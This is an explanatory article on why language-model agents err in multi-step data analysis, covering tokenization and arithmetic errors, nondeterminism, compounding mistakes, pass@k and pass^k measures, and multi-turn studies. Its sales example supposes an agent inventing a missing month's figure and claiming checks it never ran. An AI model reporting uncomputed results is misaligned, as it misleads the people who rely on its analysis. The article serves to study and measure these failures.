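# Weaknesses of ChatGPT-era language models as agents in multi-step data analysis

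## How a chat model becomes a data-analysis agent

A data-analysis agent is a language model that carries out an analysis in many small steps. At each step it writes code or a database query, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next step. People use such agents to clean spreadsheets, query company databases, fit statistical models and write up the results. The technology descends from ChatGPT, the chat program OpenAI released in November 2022, and has inherited some of its weaknesses. An agent may be inconsistent, giving different answers to the same question an hour apart or losing track of its earlier work. It may report results that no computation produced. It may also mishandle numbers, for instance by misplacing a digit or averaging the wrong values. Models in 2026 differ greatly from those of 2022, so evidence is needed to judge how far these weaknesses persist, and understanding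 that evidence requires some knowledge of how these systems work.

### Text, one token at a time

ChatGPT began as a model that could only continue a text. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, the company tuned that model, GPT-3.5, for dialogue using human demonstrations and people's preferences between alternative replies. A chat-based language model is any model trained this way, first to continue text and then for dialogue.

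Tuning changes which replies are likely, but the basic operation stays the same: the model receives a text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". "Right", "around" and "back" would all do, and the model assigns a probability to each. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next prediction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, write the rule as a product:

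p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability of a text as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The model produces numbers the same way it produces words, by picking tokens that are likely given the text so far. A long number may span several tokens, which is one possible source of wrong digits. Since every token depends on all the earlier ones, a wrong subtotal in line three is part of the input for line four.

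OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, calls each request to the model "independent and stateless". The model seems to remember a conversation because the surrounding software sends the earlier messages, including the model's own replies, along with each new one. Everything the model can read at that point is its context. A number from the model's first reply is therefore part of the input for its third, and nothing shows whether it was checked.

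A model's context window limits the combined size of its input, its output and, for some models, the tokens they produce while reasoning. OpenAI's guide gives a window of 128,000 tokens for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A table of 6,500 orders at thirty tokens a row takes up 195,000 tokens, so a model with that window could not read the whole table at once. When a long conversation reaches the limit, the software must cut or condense older material, and it can lose a filter that the user set in the first message.

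Two runs (complete attempts at a task from a fresh start) can differ because the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, identical requests can produce different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the replies differ from that point on. In an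 analysis, one run might delete the rows with a missing amount while the other counts them as zero.

### From typed sums to a loop

ChatGPT had no calculator at launch. When a user pasted figures into a message, the model wrote out both the working and the answer as text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) states that the only thing a language model can do out of the box is "emit text". If such a model wrote that it had added up twelve columns, that claim was also just generated text, and there was no record of the calculation to check it against.

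The same March 2023 announcement introduced Code Interpreter, a tool that let the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that in this case had no internet access. Users could upload files, and the Python session lasted as long as the conversation (up to a time limit), so later code could build on earlier results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give July 6, 2023, as the date of the rollout to all paying Plus subscribers. OpenAI added support for several files at once in August and had renamed the tool Advanced Data Analysis by the end of that month.

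With Code Interpreter, the model writes Python code to do calculations instead of doing them itself. This removes one source of error but adds another, because the context holds what the model has written about the data while the Python session holds the data itself, and the two can disagree. For example, the text may state that a filter is off while the table in the session is still filtered, or the session may expire while the conversation continues as if the table were still there. Code can also run but answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. OpenAI's current documentation, *Code Interpreter*, notes that a model can keep rewriting code that fails until it succeeds, but "succeeds" means only that the code runs, so the model has no reason to rewrite code that answers the wrong question.

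Agents, which became common from 2024, extend the arrangement to more tools and many more steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the developer of Claude, describes them as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It contrasts them with workflows, in which programmers fix the order of steps in advance. An agent chooses its own order and stops when the task seems complete or it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic warns that this autonomy raises costs and can let errors compound.

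Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of data agents, write the loop as a sequence:

(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

Each a is an action, such as a query. Each D is the state of the data after that action, each o is the observation the model receives, and R is the finished product. The history of earlier triples shapes the next action. However, o gives only a partial view of D. An agent that has just merged two tables may see only the first five rows of the result and a message that the command finished. If the merge went wrong in row 3,000, the model won't see the error unless it checks further.

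The boundary between Code Interpreter and an agent is blurry. *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows ChatGPT with Code Interpreter through a charting task, where the system already splits the request into subtasks and calls the model several times. Since then, the tools have gained wider reach and agents work alone for longer. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work as an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files (*ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, its release notes for business customers).

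Every agent runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply, and a step is a single action within that turn, so one turn may contain fifty steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together", so the same model may score better or worse in a different harness.

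### An example: one year of sales

Suppose a retailer keeps its orders in twelve monthly files. Each row lists one order's number, customer number, amount in dollars and status. A separate table lists each customer's region and type (retail or wholesale). A manager sends an agent three messages.

In the first message, the user asks for the average order value by region, without refunds. The agent opens the twelve files, stacks them into one table, deletes the refunded orders and joins the result to the customer table by matching customer numbers. Then it divides each region's total order value by the region's number of orders. In the second message, the user asks for the same averages without wholesale customers. In the third, the user asks the agent to put the wholesale customers back and say how much higher the South's average is than the North's.

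| Orders counted | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds removed (first and third messages) | 240,000 ÷ 4,000 = 60.00 | 200,000 ÷ 2,500 = 80.00 | 20.00 |
| Refunds and wholesale removed (second message) | 209,000 ÷ 3,800 = 55.00 | 140,000 ÷ 2,000 = 70.00 | 15.00 |

Inconsistency is most likely to arise at the third message. The correct answer is 20.00, and an agent that leaves the wholesale filter on will answer 15.00. An agent that reloads the files to be safe may bring back the refunds along with the wholesale customers. Inala and colleagues report that when a user backtracks, ChatGPT may lose a transformation it had already made, and redoing it may give a different result. The agent has to carry all the current filters and definitions from one message to the next. Separate runs can also differ from the first step, because the manager never defined a refund. One run may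 delete every order with the status "refunded", while another deletes only rows with a negative amount.

The agent might report results it never computed. If the October file fails to open, for example, it might make up a figure that fits between those for September and November. More subtly, it might assure the manager that every customer number matches exactly one region when its log contains no such check.

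The agent can get a number wrong at almost any step. If it averages the twelve monthly averages, a January with 100 orders counts as much as a December with 900. If one file uses European notation, an order written as 1.250 dollars, meaning 1,250, turns into 1.25. If the customer table lists some Southern customers twice, the join doubles their orders without raising an error. When 500 orders worth a total of 25,000 dollars are counted twice, the South's average becomes 225,000 ÷ 3,000 = 75.00 dollars.

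### Wrong, fabricated and silent

A wrong result is one that differs from the correct answer, such as the 15.00 above. A fabricated result is one that someone or something reports as computed or observed when no computation or data produced it. The invented October figure would be fabricated even if it happened to be correct to the cent. A silent error is a mistake that raises no error message and leaves a plausible answer. One example is the 75.00, which looks as plausible as 80.00.

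Zhou and colleagues count merely incomplete outputs as "silent failures". They observe that an analysis based on a false assumption can finish without an error message, and that when a message does appear, it often comes well after the step that caused the problem. A misspelt column name, by contrast, stops the program at once and usually sets the agent back by no more than a step.

The categories overlap, since an invented October figure that misses the true value is wrong, fabricated and silent. But they call for different checks. Comparison with a known answer catches a wrong figure but misses an invented one that happens to be right. Reading the log of code and outputs reveals that the figure was invented. Both checks may miss the doubled orders if nobody has a known answer and the reader of the log does not count the rows before and after the join.

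### Counting correct runs

Because runs differ, a single success or failure proves little, and researchers often repeat each task. The chance that a single run is correct goes by the name pass@1. The chance that at least one of k runs is correct is pass@k. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run the task n times, count the c correct runs, and compute

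pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the selections with at least one success. A benchmark then averages the result over its tasks. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives a biased estimate.

If an agent answers the third sales message ten times and gets the correct answer, 20.00, in seven of them, its pass@1 is 70%. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and only C(3, 3) = 1 of them contains no correct answer, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%.

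That figure is less comforting than it looks. Chen and colleagues interpret pass@k as the best of k samples, with the choice made by an oracle that already knows the tests. Programmers often have something close to an oracle, because they can run tests on the code. A manager with three different averages on the desk does not. For work of that kind Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k runs are correct:

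pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the sales agent, pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. The same ten runs thus yield 99% for at least one success in three attempts, 70% for success on a single attempt, and 29% for success on all three. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) applies the strictest of these measures to multi-stage analysis and requires every decision to be correct on all three attempts.

Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per run will pass three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. For an average over many tasks, this holds if every task has the same success rate. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 75% on pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore distinguishes an agent whose results vary between runs from one that always fails the same tasks. Because pass^k counts only correct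 answers, an agent that doubles the same Southern orders every time and reports 75.00 in all ten runs will score zero.

### What different studies can show

A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as the length of the numbers or the number of messages a request is spread across, and holds the rest fixed. It gives the best evidence about causes, but its tasks are usually much smaller and tidier than analyzing a year of sales.

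Benchmarks give up some of that control to cover many tasks. They compare each answer with a reference answer, which is treated as correct, and so provide success rates and comparisons between models. These results depend heavily on the grading. Anthropic describes a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. A grader that checks only the last line cannot distinguish a computed 80.00 from a guessed one. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that average pass rates can hide important nuances, and the institute's staff also study the transcripts of the runs.

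Expert review suits questions that have several defensible answers, such as what counts as a refund. A specialist can follow a complete analysis and object to a choice that an answer key wouldn't cover. Expert review is slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. Reviewers also disagree.

Field reports from companies and working analysts involve real data and real consequences, and they describe problems that test designers did not anticipate. They seldom show how often a problem occurs, because people report only the errors they notice, and they are least likely to notice silent errors.

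## Controlled tests of arithmetic and of long chains of steps

One way to test a language model's arithmetic is to have it calculate without a calculator, using longer and longer numbers while everything else stays the same. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this with multiplication in *Faith and Fate*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did so 59% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% with two four-digit numbers and to 0% with two five-digit numbers.

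Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, with more carries and additions. Dziri and colleagues had models write out their working and compared every intermediate value with the correct one. They classed a wrong calculation from correct inputs as a local error, and a correct calculation from a value that was already wrong as a propagation error. Propagation errors were usually more common. The models could mostly do the single steps, but one wrong value led to errors in the later steps that depended on it.

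According to Dziri's summary, *Faith and fate* (2023), worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 59% to 92% but left it near zero on the hardest problems. The team also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, after which the model was almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written working. The steps a model writes out are therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

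Transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, now seem less inherently limited than Dziri and colleagues suspected. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, struggled mainly beyond nine digits, while GPT-4o had trouble at four. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a model that reached 100% on multi-digit multiplication after an unusual kind of training, compared with less than 1% after standard training.

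### Where the software cuts a number

Some arithmetic errors begin before the model does anything, when the software splits a number into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their software cuts long numbers into threes starting from the left. People group digits from the right, as the commas in 8,302,080 show. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, compared the two directions on additions such as this one:

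| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With the cut from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. (In other sums a group may also pass a carry to its left.)

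Cutting from the left is messier. The first pair gives 830 + 352 = 1182. The second pair gives 208 + 945 = 1153, and carrying the 1 turns 1182 into 1183. Those four digits do not fit into one token, so the answer's first token is 118. The second token is 315, which combines the leftover 3 with the 15 from the second pair. The third is 36, which combines the second pair's last digit with the 6 from 0 + 6. Two of the three answer tokens therefore mix digits from different pairs.

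Singh and Strouse added commas to numbers so that the tokenizer would group the digits from the right. On numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # or $, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas can't explain much of the gain. Adding tokens without changing how the digits were grouped did not help.

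When the answer had more digits than either number, as it does above, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right with the numbers split into tokens from the left. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which had moved into the next token, was wrong. Asking the model to repeat the problem with commas before solving it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The effect was much weaker in a June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo.

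At the time, pasting in a column of numbers without commas was riskier than pasting in the same column with commas. Many other models give each digit its own token. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on single-digit and multi-digit tokens. They found that models trained from scratch needed fewer examples with single-digit tokens, but the difference mostly disappeared when they started from an already trained model.

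### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Addition is much easier than multiplication, but models from 2025 still made mistakes on it. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave each model 10,000 addition problems, made up of 100 random pairs of whole numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for only the sum. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with some older or smaller ones. The grading was lenient, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the correct sum.

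The accuracy of every model without a code tool fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. The researchers tried several other prompts, but none raised accuracy significantly.

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In the first, misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places.

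The other pattern is the close carry, a mistake in a column whose sum just reaches or just misses the 10 needed for a carry. In 346 + 251 = 597, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 697. In 346 + 261 = 607, the tens column adds up to 10, and a model that omits the carry writes 507.

| Model | Share of its errors that fit either pattern | More common pattern |
|---|---|---|
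| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

These figures are shares of the wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model was wrong. GPT-5's lower figure means only that a larger share of its errors were of other kinds.

A misalignment is easier for a reader to notice than a close carry because it distorts most of the digits and often changes the length of the number. A close carry is a silent error in the strict sense, since it usually changes very few digits. For example, a revenue total of $8,315,204 might become $8,415,204, which looks just as reasonable.

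The way a model splits numbers into tokens evidently affects these errors too, without being their only cause. GPT-5's tokenizer still splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, they were most often off by three places, the length of a full token, while the Gemini models were typically off by one. But the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall.

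Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of the carries. A model writes a sum from the left, so it needs to know what will carry over from columns whose digits it has not written yet. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, which adds up the columns to the right with shrinking weights. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential is

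14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and rounding down gives the true carry, 1. Their hypothesis is that the model works with this potential plus some random noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, a potential of 1.51 would almost never lead to a wrong carry. A potential of 0.98 would cross the line to 1 about a third of the time. In 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues could often read the correct digit from the network's internal activity even when the model wrote a wrong one.

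### Multiplication in newer models

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba (Qwen) on the same multiplications as text, images and, where possible, audio. They measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. This is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy was often close to zero when difficulty exceeded 100. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so a wrong product from a screenshot of a table is more likely to be a calculation error than a reading error.

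Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether Wen and colleagues' account of carries also covers multiplication. They gave 16,991 problems to five small open models, which had to write the answer immediately. The best model got 60.8% right. For one of the five, Qwen3.5-2B, the noise model fitted two-digit products worse than a flat line. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such tendency to match parity.

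Results from models this small are weak evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would fail, but they show that errors can be hard to spot by eye. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which would turn an average order value of $80.00 into about $80.88.

### From digits to steps

The study of addition also contains a simple model of how errors accumulate. Let p be the chance of a mistake at one close carry. The chance of getting it right is 1 − p. If a mistake at one carry makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting two right is (1 − p)(1 − p), and the chance of getting n right is

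P(all n correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

People often estimate the chance that an agent makes no mistakes by raising its accuracy per step to the power of the number of steps. Bie and colleagues trace this formula to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. By this formula, an analysis of 33 steps with 99% accuracy per step has about a 72% chance (0.99³³) of being free of mistakes. At 98% per step, the chance is about 51%.

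Solving for n gives the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

A model with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 34 steps. With 99% accuracy the task can be about 69 steps long, and with 99.9% about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sees this as grounds for optimism, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

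All of this assumes that every step has the same risk of error, that mistakes are independent, and that one mistake permanently ruins the result. These assumptions hold fairly well for digits within a sum. Bie and colleagues picked additions with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, set p to match each model's overall error rate, and checked where the first carry error fell. The formula predicts that a model gets exactly i carries right before its first error with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed pattern was often close to that, especially for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, though several models were less likely than predicted to make an error at the last close carry.

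Chains of calculations fit a constant probability of success per step, p, less well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly older models on arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem of up to four steps and none of five or more. No constant p produces such a sudden drop, because if the chance of completing four steps is close to 100%, the chance of completing five must be too. Most of the models failed by the seventh step, and none solved any problem of twelve steps. The paper attributes the failures to compounding error, but GPT-4o Mini's results suggest that something fails at a certain length.

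### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a cleaner test of long chains. The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives one word and must look up the word's number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If "apple" stands for 45 and "chair" for −12, the totals after those two words are 45 and 33. Because the task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, any failure is a failure to carry out the instructions.

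All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of having made no errors fall below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but Qwen3-32B started well above 95%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying over a wrong total does not explain this fall. The remaining possible causes were the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

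When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. This violates the independence assumption, since an early error makes errors more likely in later steps. Larger models were no less prone to it. The researchers also report the effect in more realistic tests of agents, including one on web shopping.

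Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards correct results may also have weakened their tendency to simply continue the preceding text. For models without such reasoning, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect of earlier errors, while telling the models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

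Reasoning also lets a model do far more within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues increased the number of words per turn and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six when they had to answer directly. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
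| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about one in 540. Adding a list is easier than an analysis in which every step depends on the one before, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Even so, 2025 reasoning models make far fewer mistakes than the GPT-4 of 2023, so a forecast based on GPT-4's error rate will be far too pessimistic.

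### Mistakes that an agent repairs

The most common objection to (1 − p)ⁿ is that agents can notice a mistake and fix it. Dziri and colleagues' mathematics allows for this. Let c be the chance that an agent on a wrong track gets back on the right one at the next step, and let sₙ be the chance that it is on the right track after n steps. Then

sₙ = (1 − p) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers an agent that was right and stays right, and the second an agent that was wrong and recovers. After many steps, sₙ settles at c / (c + p). If the agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step (p) and a 9% chance of recovering (c), it has a 90% chance of being right after either 100 or 1,000 steps. If it could not recover, its chance of still being right after 100 steps would be 37%.

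The result then depends on c, the chance of recovering from an error. Dziri and colleagues assumed c was tiny because recovery in their model happens only by luck. An agent that runs code can also recover by reading an error message, inspecting a table or rerunning a calculation. Its c is close to 1 for a misspelt column name, but close to 0 for a join that counts some orders twice.

Suppose that 1% of steps go wrong and that nine in ten of these mistakes raise an error message, which the agent deals with at once. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting mistake, and the chance of a clean analysis over 33 steps rises from 72% to 97%. Over 300 steps it is still only 74%, and every remaining mistake is silent. The reply to the formula is therefore good for errors that raise a message but much weaker for silent ones, including those that cascade when later steps of a real analysis build on a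 faulty table.

### What running code removes

An agent that can run Python doesn't have to predict the digits of a sum. Python adds whole numbers of any practical length exactly, which avoids misaligned numbers and forgotten carries. The agent can also store a running total in a variable, so that a wrong sentence earlier in the conversation doesn't change it. Bie and colleagues included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it was the only one to avoid the steep decline with length. It still made some errors because it did not use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

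Even when code does the arithmetic, the model must decide what to calculate. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) compared solutions in code with solutions in ordinary language for GPT-4 and models of the Llama family. Code avoided calculation errors but led to more wrong formulas and faulty logic, particularly in everyday word problems. A model might work out the price of three apples correctly in words and then write a program that calculates something else. When Li and colleagues trained two small models to reason fully in words before writing the code, average scores on eight sets of mathematics problems rose from about 60% to 66% for one model and from 67% to 72% for the other. Current models write far better code, so these percentages are out of date.

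Such errors can still arise in many ways with the retailer's sales data. If one monthly file stores amounts in cents, Python adds a 60-dollar order to the total as 6,000 without raising an error. If the code divides the North's 240,000 dollars by its number of customers instead of its 4,000 orders, it calculates exact sales per customer, not per order. Rounding too early causes smaller errors. Averages of 80.4 and 59.6 dollars differ by 20.8, but an agent that rounds both to whole dollars first will report 20. When code cannot parse an amount stored as text, it may drop the row.

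Even after Python has printed 80.00, the language model still has to predict those digits when it writes the report. This is very easy because the correct digits are in its context, but a report may contain dozens of such figures, some of them printed many steps earlier. Software can insert the values directly from the Python session so that the model never has to retype them.

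## Experiments that reveal or change a request over several messages

In a conversation, the right thing to calculate can change with every message, as in the sales example, so an agent can do exact arithmetic and still calculate the wrong thing. To study such conversations, researchers spread a task with a known answer over several messages and compare the model's score with its score when it receives the whole task at once.

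### One request in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, introduced the method that several later studies use. They split a complete instruction into pieces and reveal at most one piece per turn. In one of their school mathematics problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. Eight snowballs melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

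In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. After the fourth message, the problem seems complete, with an answer of 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. A model that has given that answer must discard it when the fifth message arrives.

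A second language model, GPT-4o mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces of the request, and each turn it picks the one that fits best and rephrases it to suit the conversation. The model under test gets no warning that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the pieces run out, so it often gets several attempts.

Two comparison conditions give the model either the original instruction or all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. If a model does well with the list but badly with one piece per turn, information lost in the splitting can't be the cause.

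Database queries are closer to data analysis. One example in the paper is a request for the names and locations of stadiums that had concerts in both 2014 and 2015. When the request is split across messages, the user first mentions stadiums, then concerts, then 2014, then 2015, and finally the names and locations. If the model has already written a query for concerts in 2014 and adds the condition that the year is also 2015, the query returns nothing, because no concert takes place in two years. A correct query finds the stadiums for each year separately and keeps those on both lists, so the model has to restructure its earlier query instead of extending it.

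Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. The paper's introduction gives an average fall from 90% to 65%, or 25 points. The abstract gives a drop of 39%, and one figure caption gives 35%.

The results table supports the 39%, which is an average of relative losses, so a fall from 20 to 10 counts as much as a fall from 90 to 45. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, quote the same figure from the version published in 2026, which the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named one of its outstanding papers.

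The models did worse on database queries than these averages suggest. Across the 15 models, the mean score was about 88% with the original instruction, 81% with the bulleted list and 36% with one piece per turn. Rewording the instruction therefore lowered scores somewhat, but splitting it over several turns lowered them much more.

In smaller experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the loss appeared as soon as an instruction was split into two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. There was no loss in a translation task where each message added two more sentences. The earlier translations stay valid when a new sentence arrives, whereas a new filter in the sales example changes every average.

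### Good runs and bad runs

Each model attempted every instruction ten times under each condition, with scores S from 0 to 100. Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of those scores, and its unreliability as the distance between the 90th and the 10th percentiles:

aptitude = P₉₀(S)

unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

If a model writes the stadium query correctly in six of ten runs, it scores 100 six times and 0 four times. The 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

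On average, splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but much less reliably. That remaining ability is of little use to an analyst who, as with pass@k, may be unable to tell the good runs from the bad.

Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the instruction was complete. When the instruction was split over several messages, unreliability was still about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero, because small differences in an early reply carry over into all the later turns.

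Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the word "unreliability". They argue that the models are capable enough and that the failure lies in the interaction, because the model and the user have different ideas of what the user wants. The small loss of aptitude fits both that view and Laban and colleagues' own account, in which models guess at missing details too early.

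### Answering too soon

Laban and colleagues blame four behaviors, the first of which is answering too early. In the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first offered a full solution in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The researchers could not make this comparison for database queries because the models nearly always wrote a query immediately.

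The second is relying too much on earlier attempts. Models tended to patch their old answers, which grew longer with every attempt. Even correct database queries were 14% longer when the instruction was split over several messages than when it was given all at once. In a data analysis, the extra material might be an unrequested filter that the model guessed at in its first reply.

Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where each message brought new documents, 20% of the citations after eight turns pointed to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. The fourth behavior was writing too much. On database queries, runs with the shortest replies scored an average of 43.8 and runs with the longest scored 31.3, perhaps because longer replies contain more assumptions.

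All of this evidence is correlational, but the evidence on reply length is stronger. There, the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so harder instructions can't explain the difference. They didn't control for difficulty this way when comparing early and late answers.

One obvious remedy is to repeat what the user has already said. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of the tasks:

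| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
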